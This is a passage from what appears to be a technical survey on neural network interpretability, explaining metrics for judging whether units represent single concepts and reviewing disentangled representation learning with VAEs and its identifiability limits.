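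When concepts don't line up with neurons, even the size of a neuron's influence is hard to interpret. In the layer from the previous section, a rotation of 45 degrees mixes two features, so the neurons carry 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and 0.71(x₁ + x₂). If the next layer multiplies each activation by 0.71 and adds the results, the output is x₁. When only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, activation times gradient gives 0.5 for each neuron. When feature 2 is also present with a value of 1, the scores become 0 and 1, although the output doesn't depend on feature 2 and is still 1. The score along the direction of feature 1 is 1 in both cases.

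## Measuring whether a unit stands for one concept

People who call a unit a "dog detector" usually mean both that the inputs that activate it show dogs and that inputs showing dogs activate it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements for a monosemantic unit, because a unit can easily meet one without the other.

Suppose we run a network on a set of photographs, some of which show dogs. Let a unit's purity be the share of its activating photographs that show a dog, and its coverage the share of dog photographs that activate it. Two common scores combine these measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that both show a dog and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. The F1 score is 2 × purity × coverage / (purity + coverage).

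| The unit is active on | Purity | Coverage | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the dogs and nothing else | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| All the dogs and all the cars | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| All the dogs and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit in the top row is inactive on nine dogs out of ten, so it may respond to something narrower than dogs, such as spotted coats. Anyone who looks only at what activates it will see ten dogs and call it a dog detector. The unit that is active on both dogs and cars is polysemantic, but it would pass a test that used only dog photographs.

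### The strongest examples and feature visualisation

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to run the network on many inputs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, checked a rule of this kind from earlier work. Under the rule, a unit is an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most show the same kind of object.

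In the image classifier AlexNet, 59 of the 60 images that most activated one unit showed Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarchs but adds far more images of other things. Monarchs make up fewer than one in 500 images in the dataset, and at the threshold with the best trade-off between hits and false alarms, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs.

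Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, but concede that this depends on how strict the definition is. They suspect that the unit responds to a feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other images. Whatever the feature is, the unit's top 60 images are a badly misleading guide to the rest of its activation range. Elhage and colleagues' toy models had the same problem, because they contained neurons that looked monosemantic only at their highest activations.

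Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, creates an input instead of searching for one:

x* = argmaxₓ a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x. A program starts with an arbitrary image, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce noise that people can't interpret. Gale and colleagues therefore used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and adjusted those numbers rather than the pixels.

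Researchers made 100 pictures for each unit and asked people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the raters said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, but for only 3% to 4% of the units in two hidden layers. The raters had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so these figures understate how many units are interpretable. For one hidden unit, the raters saw dogs in the pictures and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

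### Network Dissection

Someone still has to interpret these pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job for convolutional networks. They assembled a dataset in which labels mark the pixels that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They process each channel as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and record the channel's activation at every position.
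2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the IoU of the marked pixels and the labelled pixels over the whole dataset.
5. Give the channel the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided its IoU is above 0.04.

The last step's cut-off, an IoU of 0.04, is lenient. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and the concept also covers 1,000, an overlap of 77 is enough, since 77/1,923 is 0.04. But a much stricter cut-off would be hard to meet because each channel marks so few pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the channel marks 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when every marked pixel is inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

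They also asked people whether the labels fitted the regions that most activated each channel of an AlexNet that classifies places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because the dataset has few concepts that match the simple colours and textures found there.

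Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer. The rest of the network can reverse this rotation, so accuracy doesn't fall, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that concepts line up with the channels more than with arbitrary directions, as one would hope in a layer with a privileged basis.

Network Dissection is seriously limited as a test for polysemanticity because it gives each channel only the best label, even when several concepts pass the cut-off. A channel that responds to both cats and cars could therefore be labelled a cat detector. A channel whose concept is missing from the dataset gets no label. Gale and colleagues also looked at the units with the highest scores for "bus" in three other networks, and none of them met the 75% rule for its top 60 images.

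### The class selectivity index

With a label for the whole image rather than for each pixel, one can compare a unit's average activation across classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, use the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class with the highest average, and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

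The index can also give a high score to a unit that responds to several classes, which is a worse error for our purposes. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and a unit averages 10 on cats, 10 on sports cars and 0 on everything else. Then μ_rest is 10/999, or about 0.01, and the index is 0.998. The unit is clearly polysemantic, but its index is almost perfect because sports cars are averaged with 998 classes for which the unit averages 0. High scores are also common. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in one AlexNet layer scored above 0.9.

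*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines another index from the class labels of the images that activate a unit most strongly, weighted by activation. The index is 0 when each of these images has a different class. Since it uses only these images, it can't measure coverage.

### Coherence scores

Both indices need class labels, and a unit that responds to fur or wheels won't match any one class. Coherence scores avoid labels by comparing the images themselves. A network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

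Bağcı and colleagues take the 100 images that activate a unit most and average the similarity over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations. With embeddings eᵢ of length 1 and weights wᵢ, the score is

C = (‖Σ wᵢeᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢ²) / ((Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ²)

Suppose there are four images with equal weights, two of cats with identical embeddings and two of cars with identical embeddings at right angles to those of the cats. Two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, so the score is 1/3. The formula gives the same result, (8 − 4)/(16 − 4) = 1/3. Bağcı and colleagues also divide the top 30 images into two clusters and calculate 1 minus the similarity of the clusters' centres. A high value suggests that the unit responds to two different things.

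The result depends on which embeddings are used. Bağcı and colleagues take the embeddings for C from the network under study, so that the score reflects only distinctions the network makes. But the measure then has the same biases as the network. If the network represents huskies and wolves almost identically because both usually appear in snow, a unit that mixes them will look coherent. An outside model such as CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space, is more independent, though it may have learned the same association from similar photographs.

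The choice of measure can change whether a method appears to help. In one of Bağcı and colleagues' comparisons, a method that rewrites a layer as combinations of new units raised the average C from 36% to 51%, but with CLIP embeddings and the top 30 images, the average similarity fell from 60% to 56%. Three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, compared grids of nine top images and chose this method's units over those of every other method. Bağcı and colleagues call such measures proxies and use several of them together, which seems wise.

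### The Polysemanticity Index

A low coherence score may mean that a unit responds to a few distinct concepts, or that it responds to nothing recognisable. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to identify the units that respond to distinct concepts. For each channel, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, embed them with CLIP, group them into two to five clusters, and then compute three scores.

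The separation score S compares distances within and between clusters. If a patch has an average distance a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.75. S is the average silhouette over all patches.

The label score Q is the normalised mutual information between clusters and image classes. It is 0 if a patch's cluster gives no information about its class, and 1 if clusters and classes correspond perfectly.

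The naming score D uses CLIP to compare each cluster's average embedding with 1,602 short texts. It is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters, so it is high when each cluster has one clear name.

A clustering algorithm will find clusters even in random data, so the raw scores mean little by themselves. Gupta and Kumar therefore recompute each score on 20 randomised versions of the data, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for what chance alone would produce. They express the real score as a number z of standard deviations above that mean and convert it to a value between 0 and 1:

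1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and a score two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a channel gets a high index only if all three are high. The index is 0.125 if all three are at chance and 0.68 if all three are two standard deviations above it.

Gupta and Kumar tested the last two stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier. In their table, the probability that a real channel has a higher index than a randomised one is 0.987 for the last stage and 0.940 for the stage before it, but their text gives 0.599 for the last stage. The median index in the last stage was above the 75th percentile in the stage before it. One channel with a high index had responses split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while one with a lower index responded consistently to dog faces.

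These results warrant caution for several reasons. Gupta and Kumar say they randomised the data for S by rotating the embeddings. Rotation preserves every distance, so it should not change the silhouettes, yet they report that S perfectly separates real from randomised channels in the last stage. Their actual procedure may have differed from the description. D never compares the clusters with one another, so two clusters could both have the clear name "dog". Q favours concepts that match classes, and such concepts are more common in late layers, so the trend with depth may partly show that late concepts are easier to name.

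The rankings aren't very stable either. With 10 patches per channel rather than 50, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.21, and with 40 patches it was only 0.42.

In ten high-scoring channels, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch of an image with another from the same cluster. This raised the activation by an average of 0.15 on a scale relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered the activation, which is odd because a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both clusters. The index looks useful for choosing which channels to inspect, but I wouldn't read it as a count of the concepts in a channel.

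### Descriptions that predict activations

Another approach is to describe a unit in words and check how well the description predicts the unit's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) did this for about 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. A larger model, GPT-4, wrote a description of each neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

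For example, suppose the actual activations on four tokens are 5, 0, 3 and 0, and the predictions are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.94. Predicting activity where there is none or missing real activity would lower the correlation, so the score should in principle reflect both purity and coverage.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 neuron descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They put words that fit each description into new sentences, and only 64% of those words activated the neuron. They also collected text that activated the neuron, and only 50% of it fit the description. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in a test sentence but active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test is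 strict because it counts any activation above zero.

The original scores missed these errors because Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about every "2001", but this affects the score only if a random excerpt contains that year. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, the original score was almost unrelated to F1, with a correlation of −0.1.

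Oikarinen and Weng (2024) applied simulation to image models and computed the correlation over all the images, rather than over a sample that favours those with the strongest activations. Bağcı and colleagues use a version of this method. They choose one concept per unit using one set of images, then use an image-text model to estimate how strongly the concept is present in other images, and predict the unit's activations from that. The average correlation was only 0.10 for the original units in one layer of the image model DINOv2, and 0.34 for the best set of separated units. So a unit's label may fail to predict much of its activity, even when the images that activate it most are very coherent.

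### Tests of the metrics

A good metric should penalise both overly broad and overly narrow descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has the same perfect purity as "pet", because every active picture shows an animal. "Dog" has perfect coverage, because both dogs activate the unit. IoU penalises both descriptions, giving 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

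Perhaps the most common evaluation is to show people the examples that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. This measures only purity, so vague descriptions score well. Oikarinen and colleagues call purity "recall" and coverage "precision", while Gale and colleagues use the words the other way round.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics. Both tests start with the correct concept for a unit and the list of inputs that contain it. The missing labels test deletes about half the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until the list is about twice as long, which makes the concept too broad. A metric's score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several image and language models.

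| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 98.7% | 0% |
| Coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation over the strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, with both real and simulated units. Only five passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines purity and coverage across all thresholds.

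Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one in 10,000 inputs, doubling its labels adds one error per 10,000, and accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.99%. For simulated units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except purity passed the extra labels test. But many real units are active far less often, and some methods deliberately make them rarely active.

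Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known concepts, such as the output neurons of a classifier, to check whether each metric ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and purity 0.67. Correlation scored 0.66 when computed over only the most strongly activating inputs and some random ones, the kind of sample Bills and colleagues used.

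Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. They found, for instance, that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. A more basic limitation is that a good score doesn't show that the unit stands for *one* concept. "Cat faces or the fronts of cars" accurately describes a neuron that responds to both, and all five passing metrics would give it a high score. Someone still has to judge whether the description names one concept or two.

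### Requiring an effect on behaviour

A unit with perfect purity and coverage may still have little effect on the output, so some definitions also require that changing the unit changes the behaviour that depends on the concept.

Huang and colleagues test this with activation patching. For a neuron thought to represent years, they can give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the prompt says 2010. If the neuron does represent years, the model should answer 2011 instead of 2001. They found little or no sign of such effects for the neurons Bills and colleagues had described.

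Like the ablation of single units, this test can miss redundant neurons. Failures are therefore evidence against the neuron representing the concept by itself, but it may still play a part. Work on class selectivity also suggests that a clear response doesn't imply a large effect. Morcos and colleagues found that ablating highly selective units had no more effect than ablating others, although *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes conflicting results from later ablation studies.

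## Training latent variables that each follow one factor of variation

Most neurons in ordinary networks do badly on the tests in the previous section. The older kind of disentangling instead trains a new network to keep the factors of variation in separate variables from the start. Much of this work uses a generative model called the variational autoencoder (VAE).

### The variational autoencoder

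An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list, as the toy models of superposition do. In a VAE these numbers are the latent variables, or latents. The model processes an image in three steps:

1. The encoder takes the image x and produces a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent.
2. The program draws a random value zⱼ for each latent from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
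3. The decoder turns the list z into a reconstruction of the image.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all the images:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder produces. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution in which every latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. For normal distributions it equals

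½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image has a KL penalty of zero, but it gives the decoder no information. A latent with mean 1.5 and variance 0.04 has a penalty of 2.25. Because greater precision increases the penalty, training makes a latent precise only where that improves the reconstruction enough to compensate.

### A heavier penalty

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the second term by a constant:

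E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to separate the factors, because it limits how much information the latents can carry and pushes them towards a prior in which they are independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) also attributes the separation to the limit on information.

A small example helps explain why a penalty on precision should keep factors in separate latents. Suppose images vary in size and tilt, independent factors that each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A good reconstruction needs a noise variance of 0.01 for size, but 0.25 is good enough for tilt. If each factor has its own latent, and each latent has an overall variance of 1, the average penalty on a latent with noise variance σ² is −½ ln σ². That is 2.3 for size and 0.7 for tilt, or 3.0 in total.

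If the two latents are rotated by 45 degrees, each carries a mixture of size and tilt. The noise in the two latents is independent, so the noise variance in the size is the average of theirs. To keep it at 0.01 with the smallest penalty, both latents need a variance of 0.01, which gives a penalty of 4.6 and makes the tilt more precise than it needs to be. This penalty is 1.6 higher than when each latent carries one factor, and β multiplies the difference. If both factors needed the same precision, rotating the latents would not change the penalty.

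Higgins and colleagues found that separation first improved and then got worse as β increased, because too high a β leaves the network with so little capacity that it has to combine several factors. Even at good values of β, reconstructions were often blurry, and factors that change only a few pixels could disappear.

### Traversing the latents of a dataset of shapes

Higgins and colleagues built a dataset, now called dSprites, in which they knew every factor of variation. It contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a heart, an oval or a square, showing each shape in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations.

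In a latent traversal, researchers encode an image, change one latent in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode each version to see what that latent does. If the latent follows only horizontal position, the shape in the image should move sideways without growing or turning.

A β-VAE with ten latents and β = 4 came close to having each latent follow one factor. One latent followed the shape's horizontal position, another its vertical position and a third its size, while two followed its rotation, roughly as sine and cosine. These two went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The researchers list no latent for the type of shape, and call the result good but not perfect. In the ordinary VAE, all but one of the latents mixed at least two factors.

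The β-VAE and the ordinary VAE were compared numerically using pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the others. The absolute differences between the two images' latents were averaged across pairs with the same shared factor, and a linear classifier was trained to identify that factor from the averages. The classifier was right 99.23% of the time for the β-VAE and 61.58% for the ordinary VAE.

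This score has a serious flaw. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows a β-VAE that ignores rotation completely but still scores 100% when shape is left out of the test. The classifier can recognise pairs with the same rotation because every other factor differs between them. In the original results, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pixels vary most, scored 84.9%, well above the VAE, even though Higgins and colleagues write that such components don't generally line up with the factors.

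### Penalising dependence alone

Kim and Mnih looked for a way to separate factors without making reconstructions so much worse. They started from a known result that splits the VAE penalty into parts, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split it further. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty is

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

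Here q(z) is the distribution of the latents pooled over all the images. The first part is the mutual information between image and latents, which is how much the latents reveal about the image. The second is the total correlation, which is zero only if the latents are independent. For two latents that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, it is 0 if they are independent and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two are always equal. The third part measures how far each latent's own distribution is from its prior.

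β-VAE increases the penalty on all three parts, including the information that the decoder needs. Kim and Mnih's method, FactorVAE, penalises only the total correlation more heavily:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE keeps a weight of 1 on the first and third parts and gives the total correlation a weight of β. The two objectives are the same if γ = β − 1, but the methods estimate the total correlation differently. FactorVAE shuffles each latent separately across a batch of images, which breaks any dependence between latents but keeps each latent's values. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real lists of latents from shuffled ones. If D(z) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a list z is real, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real lists approximates the total correlation. β-TCVAE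 estimates the total correlation directly from the batch, without a second network, but its estimate is biased.

Both papers report a better trade-off than β-VAE. But a low total correlation doesn't prove that the latents are useful or that each follows one factor. Kim and Mnih note that it is zero when the latents carry no information about the image. In the example of size and tilt, it is zero both before and after the rotation, because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance leaves them independent. The extra penalty of 1.6 came entirely from the mutual information, which neither method penalises more than an ordinary VAE does.

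### Scores for separated latents

A better score should detect both latents that mix factors and factors spread over several latents. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, measure these separately. They train a model to predict each known factor from all the latents, and record how important each latent is for each prediction. Suppose the importances are as follows.

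| | Position | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The disentanglement score asks whether each latent matters for only one factor. We divide each row by its sum to get proportions P, and calculate

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

where K is the number of factors, here 2, and a proportion of 0 contributes nothing. Latents 1 and 3 each matter for one factor and score 1. Latent 2 matters equally for both and scores 0, so it is the counterpart of a polysemantic neuron. The overall score weights each latent by its share of the total importance. These shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives 0.8.

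The completeness score measures how close each factor comes to depending on only one latent. It uses the same formula on the columns, with logarithms to the base of the number of latents, here 3. For position, the proportions are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the score is 0.54. Size has the same score, so the average is also 0.54. The third measure, informativeness, is the error in predicting the factors, so a lower value is better.

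Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) instead. For each factor vₖ, they find the two latents that carry the most information about it, z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

H(vₖ) is the entropy of the factor, which is the most information any latent could carry about it. If one latent carries 90% of the information about position and the next best carries 10%, the gap for position is 0.8. After a 45-degree rotation, two latents carry equal amounts, so the gap is 0.

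The scores penalise different faults. If two of ten latents matter equally for rotation, as its sine and cosine might, rotation has a completeness of 0.70 but a gap of 0. MIG can also miss the fault that matters most for interpretation, which is one latent encoding several factors. If one latent determines both position and size and matters equally for both, and no other latent carries information about either, MIG is a perfect 1 but the disentanglement score is 0.

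The ranking of methods also depends on the test. On 200,000 computer-generated pictures of a teapot, Eastwood and Williams found that the ordinary VAE (0.67) and β-VAE (0.66) scored almost the same on disentanglement when a linear model predicted the factors. InfoGAN, a different kind of generative model, scored higher (0.75), although Higgins and colleagues had scored it far below β-VAE on their shapes. With a nonlinear model, the scores were 0.86 for the VAE, 0.90 for β-VAE and 0.91 for InfoGAN. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) still described finding a reliable and consistent metric as a major challenge.

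All these scores also require the true factors, which researchers usually know only for artificial data.

### Why the data alone can't identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

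For independent normal factors of equal variance, a rotation is such a function. For other distributions, the proof builds one in three steps:

1. Convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles.
2. Rotate the list, using a rotation matrix with no zero entries.
3. Convert each entry back to the original distribution, again by matching percentiles.

Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.50 and 0.84. The standard normal values at the same percentiles are 0 and about 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives −0.71 and 0.71, and converting these back gives 0.24 and 0.76. If we do this for every pair of values, the new numbers are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both factors.

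Suppose f is an invertible function that mixes the factors z. A decoder that first undoes f will produce the same images from f(z) as the original decoder does from z. The factors and their mixtures therefore explain the dataset equally well, and no number of images can show which explanation is correct. Any method that uses only the images must fail for at least one of the two explanations. The result resembles older theorems about nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them.

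Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and that real data may have structure that rules out the mixed explanations. A learning method also has biases, such as the bias toward separate noise in the example of size and tilt. These can lead to the right factors, but only if they suit the data. The bias toward separate noise doesn't help if size and tilt need equal precision.

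### Results from 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained six VAE variants, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths for each variant and 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. In total they trained more than 12,000 models, which would take about two and a half years to repeat on a single graphics processor.

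No variant was consistently the best. On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in a model's disentanglement score. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. A lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The ranges of penalty strength were fixed in advance, so some variants might do better with values outside them, but more tuning wouldn't remove the effect of the seed.

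Good models are also hard to pick out after training, because reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels were poor guides to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the variant and penalty strength that scored best with one seed and reusing them with another. On the same dataset and metric, this did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the metric changed too.

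As intended, stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the randomly drawn latents. But for most variants, the total correlation of the encoder's means rose, and researchers usually use these means as the representation. Models with better disentanglement scores also didn't reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task, though Locatello and colleagues are cautious about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that the metrics don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

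### What makes factors identifiable

Extra assumptions or information can rule out the mixed explanations. The oldest approach restricts how the factors combine. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which one coordinate must be 0 when the other is at its maximum of 1.41. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, so requiring independence identifies the original axes. This fails for two normal factors, which form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. It also fails if the mixture can be nonlinear, because a nonlinear function can reshape the diamond into a square whose coordinates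 are independent but still mix the factors.

Another approach uses an auxiliary variable observed alongside the data, such as the time of a recording. Suppose two independent normal factors both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but the variance of the first rises to 4 in the afternoon. After a 45-degree rotation, the variables are still uncorrelated in the morning but have a covariance of 1.5 in the afternoon. Only the original factors are independent at both times. Locatello and colleagues cite results of this type by Hyvärinen and Morioka for nonlinear mixtures that change over time. The nonlinear case needs stronger conditions, including enough variation between periods.

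Weak supervision gives partial information about the factors without labelling their values. For instance, we might know that two photographs show the same object under different lighting. If object and lighting have separate latents, only the lighting latent changes across the pair, whereas in a mixed representation both latents change. Such pairs separate what the photographs share from what they don't, but not two factors that always change together. Locatello and colleagues also suggest letting a system interact with its surroundings, because its actions can change some factors and not others.

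### Comparing latents with neurons in a monkey's brain

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether β-VAE latents correspond to single neurons in a brain. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-responsive area of the macaque brain, made while two monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs.

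A neuron's alignment score comes from predicting its firing rate from the model's latents, using a method that favours few nonzero weights. The score is high if one latent has nearly all the weight, so it works like completeness with neurons in place of factors. β-VAEs scored higher than every other model in the comparison, including ordinary VAEs, image classifiers and a face model designed partly by hand. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those that similarly sized groups of real neurons got when compared with the whole population.

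The alignment fell sharply when Higgins and colleagues replaced the recordings with random weighted sums of the neurons' responses. This suggests that the alignment depends on the individual neurons, and not just on the information in the population. Bau and colleagues similarly found fewer concept detectors after rotating the channels of an image network.

The researchers also reconstructed new faces by estimating each latent from its best-matching neuron and passing the estimates to the decoder. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, compared with 27 for an ordinary VAE and 30 for a plain autoencoder. People judged its reconstructions better than the plain autoencoder's and about as good as the VAE's.

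The study also partly addresses the problem of choosing a model without labels. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment with the neurons correlated at 0.96 with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, a score that can be computed without knowing the true factors. The relationship also held among models with the same β.

It is less clear how meaningful the latents are. When 300 people chose among 17 options to describe each of 11 latents, an average of 32% agreed on one label, compared with 12% by chance. For one latent, only 11% agreed. The β-VAE also captured only some of the ways faces differ. Only about 10% of neurons had a single latent that explained more than half of the variance that all 50 variables of the hand-designed model explained together. Higgins and colleagues conclude that the brain may plausibly learn by a similar objective, but a match between finished representations is weak evidence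 that they arose in the same way.

Soulos and Isik (2024) found in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* that raters could interpret most of their model's latents and that these latents predicted people's brain scans well. Such scans combine the activity of many neurons, so they can't show whether single neurons follow single factors.

### Realistic data and newer models

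Most of the early results come from small images of shapes, chairs, faces and similar objects. The workshop report *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (2025) describes significant progress from such artificial benchmarks towards realistic uses. It includes work on image editing, autonomous driving and brain recordings.

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For sequences such as videos, *DiffSDA* (2025) separates what stays constant, such as a person's identity, from what changes, such as their movements. It reports better results than earlier methods on real data, and notes that earlier work often used toy datasets. Diffusion models still face the same theoretical problem. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*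 (2026), which breaks images into components that can be recombined, restates that the fully unsupervised problem is ill-posed without additional assumptions.

Other recent methods build extra information into the task. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, separate factors common to several conditions, such as different patients or treatments, from factors specific to each condition. They list several recurring faults in earlier variational methods, including condition-specific variables that carry no information and independence assumptions that don't fit the data. Their method reconstructs the data from both the shared and the specific variables so that both sets stay informative. Rizou, Frossard and Thanou (2026), in *RePercENT*, use several types of data about the same subject, such as medical images and clinical reports, and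 look for factors that two types share or that only one contains. They report competitive performance on tasks ranging from sentiment analysis to tumour classification, with much less computation than earlier approaches.

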